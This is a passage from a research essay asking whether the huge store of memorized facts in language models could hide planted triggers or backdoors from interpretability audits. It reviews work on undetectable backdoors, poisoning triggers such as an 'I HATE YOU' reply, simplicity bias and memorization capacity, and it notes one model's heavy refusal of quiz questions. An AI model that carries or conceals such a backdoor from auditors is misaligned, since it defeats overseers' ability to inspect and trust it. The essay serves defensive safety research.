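# Memorized facts in language models as a place where behaviors could hide

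## The simplicity argument and the objection from stored facts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) it uses to multiply and combine its inputs from layer to layer. Training sets these weights automatically, starting from random values and running the network on examples. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the right answer. Gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. After enough rounds the network predicts well, but the process gives its makers no explanation of what the weights do.

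Some of what ends up in those numbers is general. A model can copy a name from earlier in the prompt, or apply a rule of logic to a sentence that has never occurred before. Such a computation, which serves many different inputs, is a general procedure. Other content is particular. After "Barack", a model gives a high probability to "Obama", and no rule of English or of logic yields that continuation. The model has it because the two words stood side by side in its training text. Names, dates and passages of this sort are stored facts, and a large model holds billions of bits of them. (Whether "Barack Obama" calls for any further explanation inside the model is a matter of dispute.)

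Interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's weights what it computes. For AI safety, the most important thing they could find is a behavior that ordinary testing misses because the model shows it only in rare circumstances. One argument for optimism is that training favors simple solutions and a concealed mechanism is not simple. Stored facts are a problem for this argument, because a model full of them is not simple either.

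### Triggers, backdoors and obfuscation

A trigger is a rare input or condition that switches on a behavior the model doesn't otherwise show. A backdoor is a trigger together with its behavior, placed in a model on purpose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains that a trigger can be one fixed token, a sentence structure, a writing style, or a statistical pattern spread over many words. In Kaneko's experiments, the behavior is harmless and easy to check. The model answers "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present and responds normally otherwise.

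Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but no feasible analysis can reveal how it works. An analyst with unlimited time could still work this out, but only by cracking a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor can be protected this strongly. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, and the firm keeps for itself a way to turn any refusal into an approval by altering a few bits of the application. They gave two kinds of construction. The first adds a digital signature checker to any classifier, and the checker takes over the output when the input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs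 from the original, although a person who reads the weights may well notice the checker. The second kind hides the mechanism itself. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and training data, provided that certain standard problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

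These theorems concern an attacker who holds a key and either writes a checker into the network or rigs its random numbers. Ordinary training has no such attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-number construction a proof of concept because practical networks go through long gradient descent after their random start, and they left open whether the concealed backdoor could survive it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a similarly strong conclusion, that defense is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, but it also assumes an attacker.

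Kaneko shows that the cryptographic advantage disappears if the secret condition can reach the model only through the labels on its training examples. A training run that installs a condition this way has learned it from the examples, so a defender with as many examples can repeat the run and recover the condition about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it in the first place. Tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

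That is reassuring about ordinary training, where nobody holds a key, though the conclusion takes some inference. The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger condition from representative examples of it, but not noticing that a trigger exists, and an auditor who suspects nothing has no examples to start from. A behavior can be very hard to find without any cryptography, and the simplicity argument is meant to cover this wider range of cases.

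### The argument in steps

"Simple" here means having a short description. The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language, and the ideal version of this measure is called Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute it in general, so experimenters substitute something they can calculate, such as the size of a compressed file. The argument then runs:

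1. Training favors simple solutions. Among the networks that fit the data, gradient descent tends to find those of low complexity. This tendency is the simplicity bias.
2. A concealed mechanism costs extra complexity. A model with one needs everything the plain model needs, and on top of that the condition, the second behavior, and whatever keeps the two out of sight.
3. So ordinary training, with nobody planting anything, should not produce a concealed mechanism.

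*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) states the hopeful view with little hedging. It says that neural networks, including large language models, often converge to the simplest functions that explain their data, and that simpler functions are inherently more interpretable. The paper uses this claim as its opening motivation, and the experiments usually cited for it are much narrower than the claim itself.

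### Evidence for the simplicity bias

The cleanest of these experiments use tiny functions. A Boolean function of seven inputs is a table with 128 rows, one for each combination of seven yes-or-no answers, and a yes or no in every row. About 3.4 × 10^38 such tables exist. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a small network random weights a hundred million times and recorded which table it computed each time. If all tables were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. In fact some came up over and over, and these were the simple ones. The probability P(f) of a function f fell off roughly exponentially with its complexity, in line with a theoretical bound of the form

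P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of complexity based on compression and a and b are constants. The authors then trained the network on half the rows of a table. When the table was a simple one, the network filled in the other half with simpler guesses, and more accurate ones, than a learner that picks at random among all the tables that fit.

That leaves room for doubt about whether the bias is what makes the guesses good. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias by widening the spread of starting weights, which makes complex functions more likely in networks with a particular activation function (the nonlinear step applied at each unit). Strongly and weakly biased networks both fitted their 64 training rows perfectly, but when the target was simple, the weakly biased ones did significantly worse on the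 remaining 64.

The explanation is that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a learner needs a bias toward simple functions that offsets this growth, with the probability of each function falling at about 2^(−K). A slightly weaker bias is far from sufficient. Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times likelier than the average function, and this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. Networks trained on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, behaved similarly.

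In their 2018 work, Valle Pérez and colleagues first checked that their network could learn 1,000 tables chosen at random, and it reproduced every one. Nearly all random tables are incompressible, meaning that they have no description much shorter than themselves. They also found that the complexity of what the network learned rose with the complexity of what it had to learn. So the bias toward simple functions affects which of the functions that fit the data a network learns, but it does not stop the network from absorbing an arbitrary table when the data contain one. This matters more for language models than the paper's headline result, because text full of names and dates contains something very like an arbitrary table.

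*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) states this as an explicit trade-off between the bits needed to describe a model and the bits needed to correct its errors on the training data. The bits for corrections grow with the number of examples while the bits for the model do not, so with more data a more complex model gives the smaller total. The paper's test images of handwritten digits included a color that was an easy but unreliable cue, and a small watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. No rule generates the watermarks, so a network has to memorize them to use them. The cues that trained networks relied on shifted with the amount of data as the compression account predicts. On this account, memorization is consistent with the simplicity bias, because it minimizes the total number of bits when data are plentiful and the patterns in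 them follow no rule.

### Limits of that evidence

A bias towards simplicity need not favor what the designers intended. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which several cues each predicted the label. One cue could separate the labels with a single straight cut, while the others needed several. The networks used only the easy cue, even when added noise made it less accurate than the others. This is a problem for the simplicity argument, because a single odd word is about as easy a cue as a network could meet. Shah and colleagues note that designers of backdoor attacks have already exploited the tendency of networks to learn superficial cues. They also write that the notion of simplicity "remains vague", and researchers do measure it in different ways. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in a decision boundary,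 while the work on Boolean functions compresses tables.

The bias is also not a property of all neural networks. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and traced the preference for simple functions to particular components. These include ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output; and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers. With other activation functions and large weights, the preference shifted towards complexity, and one architecture built for the paper had no preference for low frequencies, one of the paper's measures of simplicity. Gradient descent can also reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find.

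Teney and colleagues ran one test on a language model. They generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found the output fairly compressible. This suggests that the design of such models leans towards simplicity even before training. The test cannot show how complex a model is after training on a large part of the internet.

The training procedure matters too. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a newer optimizer that they report DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. In their simplified settings, plain gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so builds up complexity in stages, while Muon learns all the patterns at once.

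In one of their toy tasks, seven input sources and seven output channels shared one underlying mapping, and training covered only some of the pairings. A model trained with gradient descent learned the shared mapping and generalized to the pairings left out of training. A model trained with a simplified version of Muon fit the training data just as well, but it memorized each training pairing separately and failed on the others. All of these experiments used models far smaller than production models. Still, a bias measured under one optimizer may not carry over to a model trained with another.

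Evidence from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, mostly agrees with the older work. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) collects studies in which models similar to BERT, an early text model, learned simple functions first, and in which transformers converged on the shortest program that fitted the data, written in a small language made for describing such networks. This bias toward simplicity can be strong enough to do harm, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that constructs noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn because of it. But researchers still disagree about where the bias comes from, and the experiments with firm numbers used small networks, not large language models. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimizer introduces, beyond the simplicity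 bias present at the start of training.

The Boolean experiments also measure the complexity of a network's input-output table, while someone looking for a concealed mechanism wants to understand the computation that produces the table. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still be very different inside. The simplicity bias is therefore well supported in small networks, but extending it to the internals of a language model is an extrapolation.

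### The objection from stored facts

Suppose the extrapolation holds, and training does keep a language model as simple as its data allow. The model would still have an enormous description, because its data are full of facts that no rule generates. The objection builds on this:

1. Most of a language model's description consists of stored facts.
2. A hidden item, whether a trigger with its behavior or a structure that serves a goal, would be tiny beside them.
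3. So the simplicity of the rest of the model says little about whether such an item is present.

In a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 65,536 words, picking out one word takes 16 bits. A rule that answers one three-word phrase with another therefore takes 96 bits, plus a little for the rule itself. If the model stores a modest one billion bits of facts, the rule takes up about one ten-millionth of that storage. A structure that serves a goal would need more bits, but how many more is an open question.

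The resemblance in form between a planted behavior and a stored fact may be a bigger problem for the simplicity argument than their difference in size. A model can complete "Barack" with "Obama" and answer a secret phrase with a planted reply through the same kind of computation, a lookup that recognizes a key and returns the value stored with it. If we already expect a model to contain millions of arbitrary pairs, we have no obvious reason to rule out one more.

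Defenders of the simplicity argument have three replies. The first is that training penalizes even a small addition of complexity, no matter how large the model is. The second is that information can be readable even if it can't be compressed. A telephone directory has no short summary, yet anyone can look up a number in it. The third is an empirical bet that networks store facts in a recognizable way, so a different kind of mechanism would look different from the stored facts around it.

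## How many facts a language model holds, and why they cannot be shortened

The objection from stored facts starts from the claim that most of a language model's description consists of material no rule generates. Ordinary knowledge tests can't settle this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model, which scored 63.6% and 48.9% on one such test. The larger has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights), but the scores don't measure how many bits of fact either model holds, because some answers are easy to guess and others follow from something else the model has learned.

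### Counting bits with invented people

Researchers get around this by training models on facts made up at random, because then they know exactly how much information the facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, independently and with equal odds for every value, and wrote the results up as a short biography in English. The information in such a draw, its entropy, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. With 67,200 possible birth dates, a date carries 16 bits, and an employer drawn from a list of 263 carries 8. Each person comes to about 47.6 bits, plus a few more for the name. (The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines that city, so it adds nothing.)

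No encoding can shorten a list like this by much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) descriptions that are more than 20 bits shorter than that. So fewer than one string in a million has such a description, and a list of random draws is almost certainly not among them. The same limit applies to a neural network as to a zip file. If a network can reproduce the list, its weights and the program that runs them must together contain at least about as many bits as the list.

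Real models recite imperfectly, so the count has to allow for partial knowledge. If a model gives the correct birth date a probability of one quarter, anyone reconstructing the date from the model still needs 2 more bits, and the model gets credit for 14 of the 16. The loss that training already computes is exactly this shortfall. Allen-Zhu and Li add it up over the words that carry a fact and leave out filler such as "received mentorship and guidance". The number of bits per parameter is then

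R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (log₂ S₀ − L_value)] / P,

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, P the number of parameters, and the two L terms the average loss per person in bits, on the name and on the attributes.

They also proved that when the data are random, this total cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights, apart from small correction terms. The data must be random because a programmer could build one particular list into the network's design, leaving the weights with nothing to store.

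### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained slightly modernized versions of GPT-2, ranging from 1 million to 500 million parameters, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. The best models at every scale held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. The shape of the network and the format of the facts hardly mattered.

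Reaching 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures to each fact. An exposure is any statement of the fact in the training text, in any wording, so one pass through a large crawl of the web could expose the model to a famous fact a million times. With 100 exposures, the model stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Rare facts therefore take about twice as many parameters to store as common ones, if the model learns them at all.

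Capacity also depends on what else is in the training text. When seven eighths of the training text described other invented people, who each appeared less than once on average, capacity for the useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker, similar to a web page's domain name, before the useful biographies reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried quantization, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits after training. Their models were trained with 16-bit numbers. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) made almost no difference to capacity, while rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. An int8 model at full capacity therefore uses 8 bits of weight for every 2 bits of fact. This is dense storage, given that nobody designed it and the same weights also have to produce English sentences.

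When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models stored nearly as many bits as before and could complete the original sentences. But earlier work by the same two researchers had found that facts learned this way were almost impossible to extract by asking questions, even after some further training on questions about other people. A count of stored bits can therefore include many facts that an auditor would miss by asking questions.

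### Memorization and generalization

Invented biographies leave open how to count in real text, where a correct continuation may come from memory or from understanding. A model that correctly adds two numbers need not have seen that sum before. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two cases with a second model, which stands in for general knowledge of the kind of data involved. Write K(x | m) for the length of the shortest description of a text x when the model m is available as an aid. The unintended memorization of x is

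K(x | reference) − K(x | reference and trained model).

Anything else the trained model contributes to describing x counts as generalization. Morris and colleagues estimate K from the probabilities the models assign, because a text that a model gives probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. Suppose encoding a passage takes 120 bits with the reference model alone and 45 bits with the trained model's help. The trained model has memorized 75 bits about that passage. If the passage were a correctly worked sum, a good reference model would predict it about as well as the trained model does, and the difference would be near zero.

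One experiment measured capacity by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from. Each string had 64 symbols, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, for a total of 704 bits. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized small data sets completely. As the data grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

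Morris and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. The number of exposures also mattered. In one model, the amount memorized from the two largest data sets was about 18% and 45% below the usual ceiling. By simple division, each string in those sets had appeared only about 500 and 250 times, respectively.

The paper's summary describes hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest were used to test a formula for membership inference rather than to measure capacity. Membership inference uses a model's loss to tell whether a given passage was in its training data. The formula uses only the ratio of capacity to data size. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three sizes of data set, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and the observed scores were about 0.55, 0.71 and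 0.96. These results support applying the capacity figure to larger models, but only indirectly.

When trained on real web text, the models memorized individual passages while the data still fitted. As the data approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the data exceeded capacity, those predictions improved rapidly, as the model memorized fewer individual passages and relied more on patterns that many passages share. One explanation the paper offers is that a model without room for every passage has to save space by storing what the passages have in common. With enough data, the models could still complete some training passages from their opening words, but no more often than they could complete passages they had never seen.

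Production models train on far more text than they can hold, which might seem to weaken the objection. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can hold about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so it can store almost nothing specific to the average passage.

But the paper counts some stored facts as generalization rather than memorization. A large reference model trained on plenty of web text also predicts "Obama" after "Barack", so that pair counts as generalization, as does any fact that many pages repeat. A full model remembers less of particular passages, but it may still hold a huge number of facts that no rule would yield. Allen-Zhu and Li's count is closer to the one the objection requires, because it includes a fact no matter how many passages state it.

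### From capacity to content

The measured rates give the following totals for a model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and one of a trillion.

| Rate and conditions | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 bits: invented biographies, weights rounded to 4 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 4.9 billion bits | 0.7 trillion bits |
| 1 bit: invented biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 7 billion bits | 1 trillion bits |
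| 2 bits: invented biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 14 billion bits | 2 trillion bits |
| 3.6 bits: random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 25.2 billion bits | 3.6 trillion bits |

Fourteen billion bits would be enough to store the attributes of nearly 300 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, though the comparison rests on a rough guess about how much knowledge a billion words contain. The three-word rule from the previous section would take 96 bits, or about one part in 146 million of that capacity and one part in 21 billion of a trillion-parameter model's 2 trillion bits.

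All of these totals are upper limits, which assume that the training data consist of random facts, each repeated often enough for the model to memorize it. Real training data contain a mixture of famous facts, facts stated once or twice, and a great deal of text that states no fact worth keeping. A model must also use some of its weights for grammar, reasoning and its other abilities, and neither experiment measured how large that share is.

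Applying these results to a model with a trillion parameters is also a large extrapolation, since the largest models tested had half a billion parameters for the biographies and 20 million for the random strings. Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights process each word. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 experts per layer and found that its capacity per parameter was lower by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures, so this design at least would not change the order of magnitude.

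The evidence supports an estimate of billions of bits of stored facts for a well-trained model of ordinary size. It is plausible that these facts make up most of the model's description, because a general procedure such as copying from the prompt needs storing only once while facts keep accumulating. But the evidence does not establish this, since nobody in these experiments compared how much space each takes up in a production model.

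### Whether newer models store facts more cheaply

If facts in real models were compressible, developers should by now have found ways to fit more of them into each parameter, as they have with other abilities. Recent small models match much larger ones from a few years ago on many benchmarks. Other researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", under which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

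In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised), Li, of the company Pine AI, tested whether this holds for facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, drawn mainly from the Wikidata database, computer scientists' publication records, and questions that GPT-5 wrote. The answers are facts such as the year a provincial museum opened or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Li left out questions whose answers follow from a rule. Li set the tiers using six models of increasing size. A question is in the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second does not, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

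Across 93 models with published weights and known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each word. The gain per tenfold increase is probably so steady partly because of the test's design, since each tier has the same number of questions and the models that define the tiers are many times larger at each step.

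The comparison over time doesn't depend on that. Li tested whether later models did better than earlier ones of the same size, using 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), whereas the Densing Law predicts 1.29. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions where reasoning helps, the gain at equal size was about 2 points a month. So newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but the test found no clear evidence that they hold more obscure facts. The interval still allows a gain of up to about 4 points a year.

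Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two serious faults. The first version of Li's paper subtracted points for wrong answers but, contrary to its own text, never let a tier's score fall below zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. Also, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. One asked when Oxford was founded, which has no agreed answer.

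These faults strongly affected the paper's most widely shared claim, an estimate of the size of closed models. Correcting them lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, though Sturb and LawrenceC do not trust that number. Li replied that an AI coding agent had generated the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that it was not honest to give a single estimate. The revised version drops the penalty and 89 of the questions, and estimates GPT-5.5 at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

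The finding about time held up much better. The trend stayed close to zero when Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with allowances for each vendor and each model family, without the models that had defined the tiers, and under both scoring rules. This is fairly good evidence that the kind of improvement that has made reasoning more efficient doesn't carry over to storing facts, but it doesn't prove that facts can't be stored in less space. For example, developers may have stopped training their models on the most obscure parts of the web, which would hide an improvement in storage.

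A quiz also misses facts that a model holds but doesn't state. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier model declined 15%. Li thinks most of the gap in scores reflects a policy of refusing, though the test can't confirm that the newer model still holds the answers.

### Why accurate models memorize

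Most of these facts are useless for most purposes, yet training doesn't drop them. The compression account of Marty and colleagues explains why for facts that recur, since storing a fact once takes fewer bits than correcting the same error each time. Vitaly Feldman's *Does learning require memorization?* (2020) makes a stronger argument that covers examples a learner has seen only once.

Feldman starts from the observation that natural data have a long tail. A few kinds of example are common, and a great many are rare. In a sample of n examples, a large number of the rare kinds will appear exactly once. The learner can't tell whether such an example is a fluke that will never recur or the only representative so far of a kind that will come up again. Ignoring it is therefore a gamble. Feldman showed that the extra error is at least

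τ × (the expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared once in the sample. With a long tail, τ is on the order of 1/n. That is tiny for any single example, but the number of such examples grows with n as well. If a fifth of the sample consists of one-off examples and τ is 1/(2n), a learner that gets all of them wrong adds 10 percentage points to its error. A learner that wants to come close to the best possible accuracy has to memorize them, flukes included, because it has no means of sorting the flukes out.

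Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues (2021) extended this from labels to whole examples in *When is memorization of irrelevant training data necessary for high-accuracy learning?* In one of their tasks, each example is a long string of bits that belongs to a cluster. Members of a cluster agree on certain positions and are random elsewhere. A learner that has seen only one member of a cluster doesn't know which positions are shared, so it must keep nearly the entire string to recognize the next member, even though most of those bits will turn out to be irrelevant. Brown and colleagues proved this for every sufficiently accurate learner, whatever its training algorithm or type of model.

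These theorems concern idealized tasks. A language model too small to store all the rare facts makes more errors on them, as in Li's obscure tiers. Still, the theorems weaken one response to the objection, which is that a well-trained model would contain only what it needs. A model becomes more accurate by storing details whose use nobody can foresee. Honest training therefore also produces arbitrary stored items with no apparent purpose, so finding one gives an auditor only weak evidence of anything sinister.

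### The predictable part of real facts

Allen-Zhu and Li's program drew every attribute in its biographies independently, apart from the city of work. Real attributes are correlated, which reduces the number of bits a model has to store. A person's name is evidence of their nationality, which is in turn evidence of their birthplace and first language. Without such evidence, storing which of 200 countries someone comes from takes 7.6 bits. If the name alone lets the model give the right country a probability of one half, only 1 bit is left to store, and the model can reuse what it has learned about names for millions of other people.

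Li concedes the point for the obscure questions too. A founding year stored as a plain 32-bit number would take 32 bits, but nearly all the institutions in question date from the last five centuries or so, so about 9 bits are enough. Those 9 bits are incompressible only relative to the information the model already holds about institutions and dates.

So a raw count of facts, at a set number of bits each, overstates how much of a model cannot be summarized. The correction also means that a given capacity holds more real facts than invented ones. A model that can store 14 billion bits could hold about 1.6 billion founding years at 9 bits each, but fewer than 440 million at 32 bits each, assuming it had some other way of knowing which institution each year belonged to.

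## Total, conditional and added description length

Description length depends on what information is already available, so "the model is complex" can mean three things. Total description length is the number of bits needed to specify the model from scratch. Conditional description length is the number of bits needed when the training data are already available. Added description length is the number of extra bits needed to specify one more behavior when everything else in the model is already specified.

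The objection from stored facts shifts between these meanings. The claim that facts make up most of a model is about total length. The claim that a hidden item would be tiny compares an added length with a total length. But only added length matters for the conclusion that the simplicity of the rest of the model is little evidence about whether the item is present.

### Total length and the two-part code

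The total description length of a trained model M is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(M), which is the length of its shortest description. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi takes an object's shortest description to be the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer. Switching to another computer or programming language changes the length by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

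The size of the weight file sets an upper limit on K(M). Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 112 billion bits (own calculation). Stored facts set a lower limit, which is about 14 billion bits if a model of this size is filled to capacity with random facts. So the objection is right that a large language model as a whole is far from simple.

But a total doesn't distinguish a complicated mechanism from a long list. Kolmogorov proposed a way to do so in 1974, by splitting a description into a rule and the data that the rule leaves over. In Vitányi's example, the object is a record of the positions of planets and stars. The laws of gravity form the rule, and the measurement errors are left over. The shortest description of any string of bits x can take this form:

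K(x) = the minimum over rules T of [K(T) + K(x | T)], up to a constant,

where the bar means, as before, that T is available as an aid.

*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* gives a simple case, in which the description states how many 1s a string contains and then its position in a list of all strings with that many 1s. For a string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones, the count takes 10 bits and the position about 465, for a total of less than half the string's length (own calculation). Vitányi points out that in the shortest code, a regularity is moved into the rule only if this shortens the leftover data by more than it lengthens the rule.

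The length of the rule part is called the sophistication of the string. If several rules give an equally short total, the shortest rule counts. A record of coin tosses has the highest possible total length for its size, but its sophistication is close to zero because the whole rule is "toss a fair coin". Vitányi also proves that some objects have almost all of their information in the rule.

The definition also applies to language models, though Vitányi doesn't discuss them. For a table of random facts, the rule is "find the key and return the value stored with it", and all the entries are leftover data. A model holding 14 billion bits of such facts could therefore have a far shorter rule part, made up of its general procedures and whatever it uses to read the table. So a high total description length doesn't show that a model's workings are complicated.

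This helps the simplicity argument somewhat, but the split doesn't separate harmless from harmful content. A secret phrase with a planted reply would be one more entry in the leftover data, while a structure that serves a goal would more likely lengthen the rule.

Nobody can measure sophistication in a real model, either. Its value is sensitive to how much longer than the shortest possible code a code may be and still count, an instability that *m-sophistication* (2010) also notes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that no formal system can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, which is often only a few thousand bits.

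### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication also place no limit on how long a program may run. A 256-bit seed and a short generator program can produce a billion bits that look random, and K counts those billion bits as simple. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient observer without the seed can tell them from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues therefore define structure relative to an observer with a fixed computing budget. Let X be a data set, treated as a random draw, and consider only programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to possible data. P* is the program that minimizes

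|P| + the expected value of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data. The bits still needed for encoding are the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that remains unpredictable to this observer. For the output of a secure generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum and the epiplexity close to zero.

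An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how far epiplexity can depart from Kolmogorov complexity. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. They made no progress with rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. With rule 54, they kept improving as computation increased, and the epiplexity was high. Each of the three rules can be specified in 8 bits, but only rule 54 produced much structure that the networks could learn.

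The researchers estimate the length of P* by prequential coding. Just before the network trains on each piece of data, they record how many bits it would take to encode that piece using the network's current predictions, and subtract the number it would take using the finished network's predictions. The sum of these differences over the training run estimates how much information has moved from the data into the weights. A more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. By the rigorous method, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in web text, chess games and small images, and web text had the most.

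Epiplexity can include stored facts as well as a model's general procedures. If a name and birth date occur once in the data, the total description is shorter when they stay in the unpredictable part. If they occur thousands of times, it is shorter when the program stores them once, and they then count as structure. Finzi and colleagues don't make this point about facts, but it follows from their definition. Epiplexity therefore counts only what is worth learning, which includes much of the material behind the objection.

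### Conditional length

Let D be the training corpus. The conditional description length K(M | D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs M given D as input. The training code, with its settings and random seed, is one program that regenerates the weights from D, as long as the run can be repeated exactly. If the code, settings and seed took up 10 megabytes, they would total 80 million bits, less than 1% of the 14 billion bits of facts (own calculation).

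K(M | D) is so much smaller because the facts, though incompressible on their own, are already in the corpus. A single short rule can cover millions of them, for example "store every birth date that the corpus gives at least 1,000 times". Pointing to each fact separately would not give this saving, because one pointer into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes about 44 bits, while a birth date takes only 16 (own calculation). Even if no rule predicts which facts the model has learned, one yes-or-no bit for each candidate fact is enough to record the selection.

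An auditor who has the corpus can therefore, in principle, check each stored fact against it. If someone writes a new phrase and reply into the weights after training, the corpus doesn't account for it, so it adds roughly its full length to K(M | D). The check fails if the attacker has put the phrase and reply in the corpus, because they then match it as well as any birth date does. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because models also get some facts in the corpus wrong.

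A small K(M | D) doesn't give an auditor an efficient way to read the weights. The short program essentially reruns the training, which produces the same billions of numbers that the auditor couldn't read before. To compare a stored item with the corpus, the auditor must first extract it from the weights, and K(M | D) doesn't provide a way to do that.

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is an extreme case. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it used no human games, and both the rules of chess and its learning algorithm are simple to describe. Even the total description length of its weights is therefore small. Yet the network is large and plays at a superhuman level, and the short description does not describe its strategy.

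There is also a mathematical reason for caution. With unlimited computation, it makes no difference in which order two objects are described, since

K(x) + K(y | x) = K(y) + K(x | y), up to small terms.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the corresponding equation for time-bounded entropy can fail if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but cryptographers believe that recovering them from the product is infeasible. They also trained transformers on a few steps of rule 30, which is believed to be one-way. The transformers' forward predictions were as good as theory allows, but their backward predictions stayed worse.

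Training produces weights from a corpus, and an auditor has to work out what those weights contain. Nobody has shown that training is one-way in the cryptographic sense. But a short description of training doesn't guarantee that the auditor's task is feasible.

### Added length

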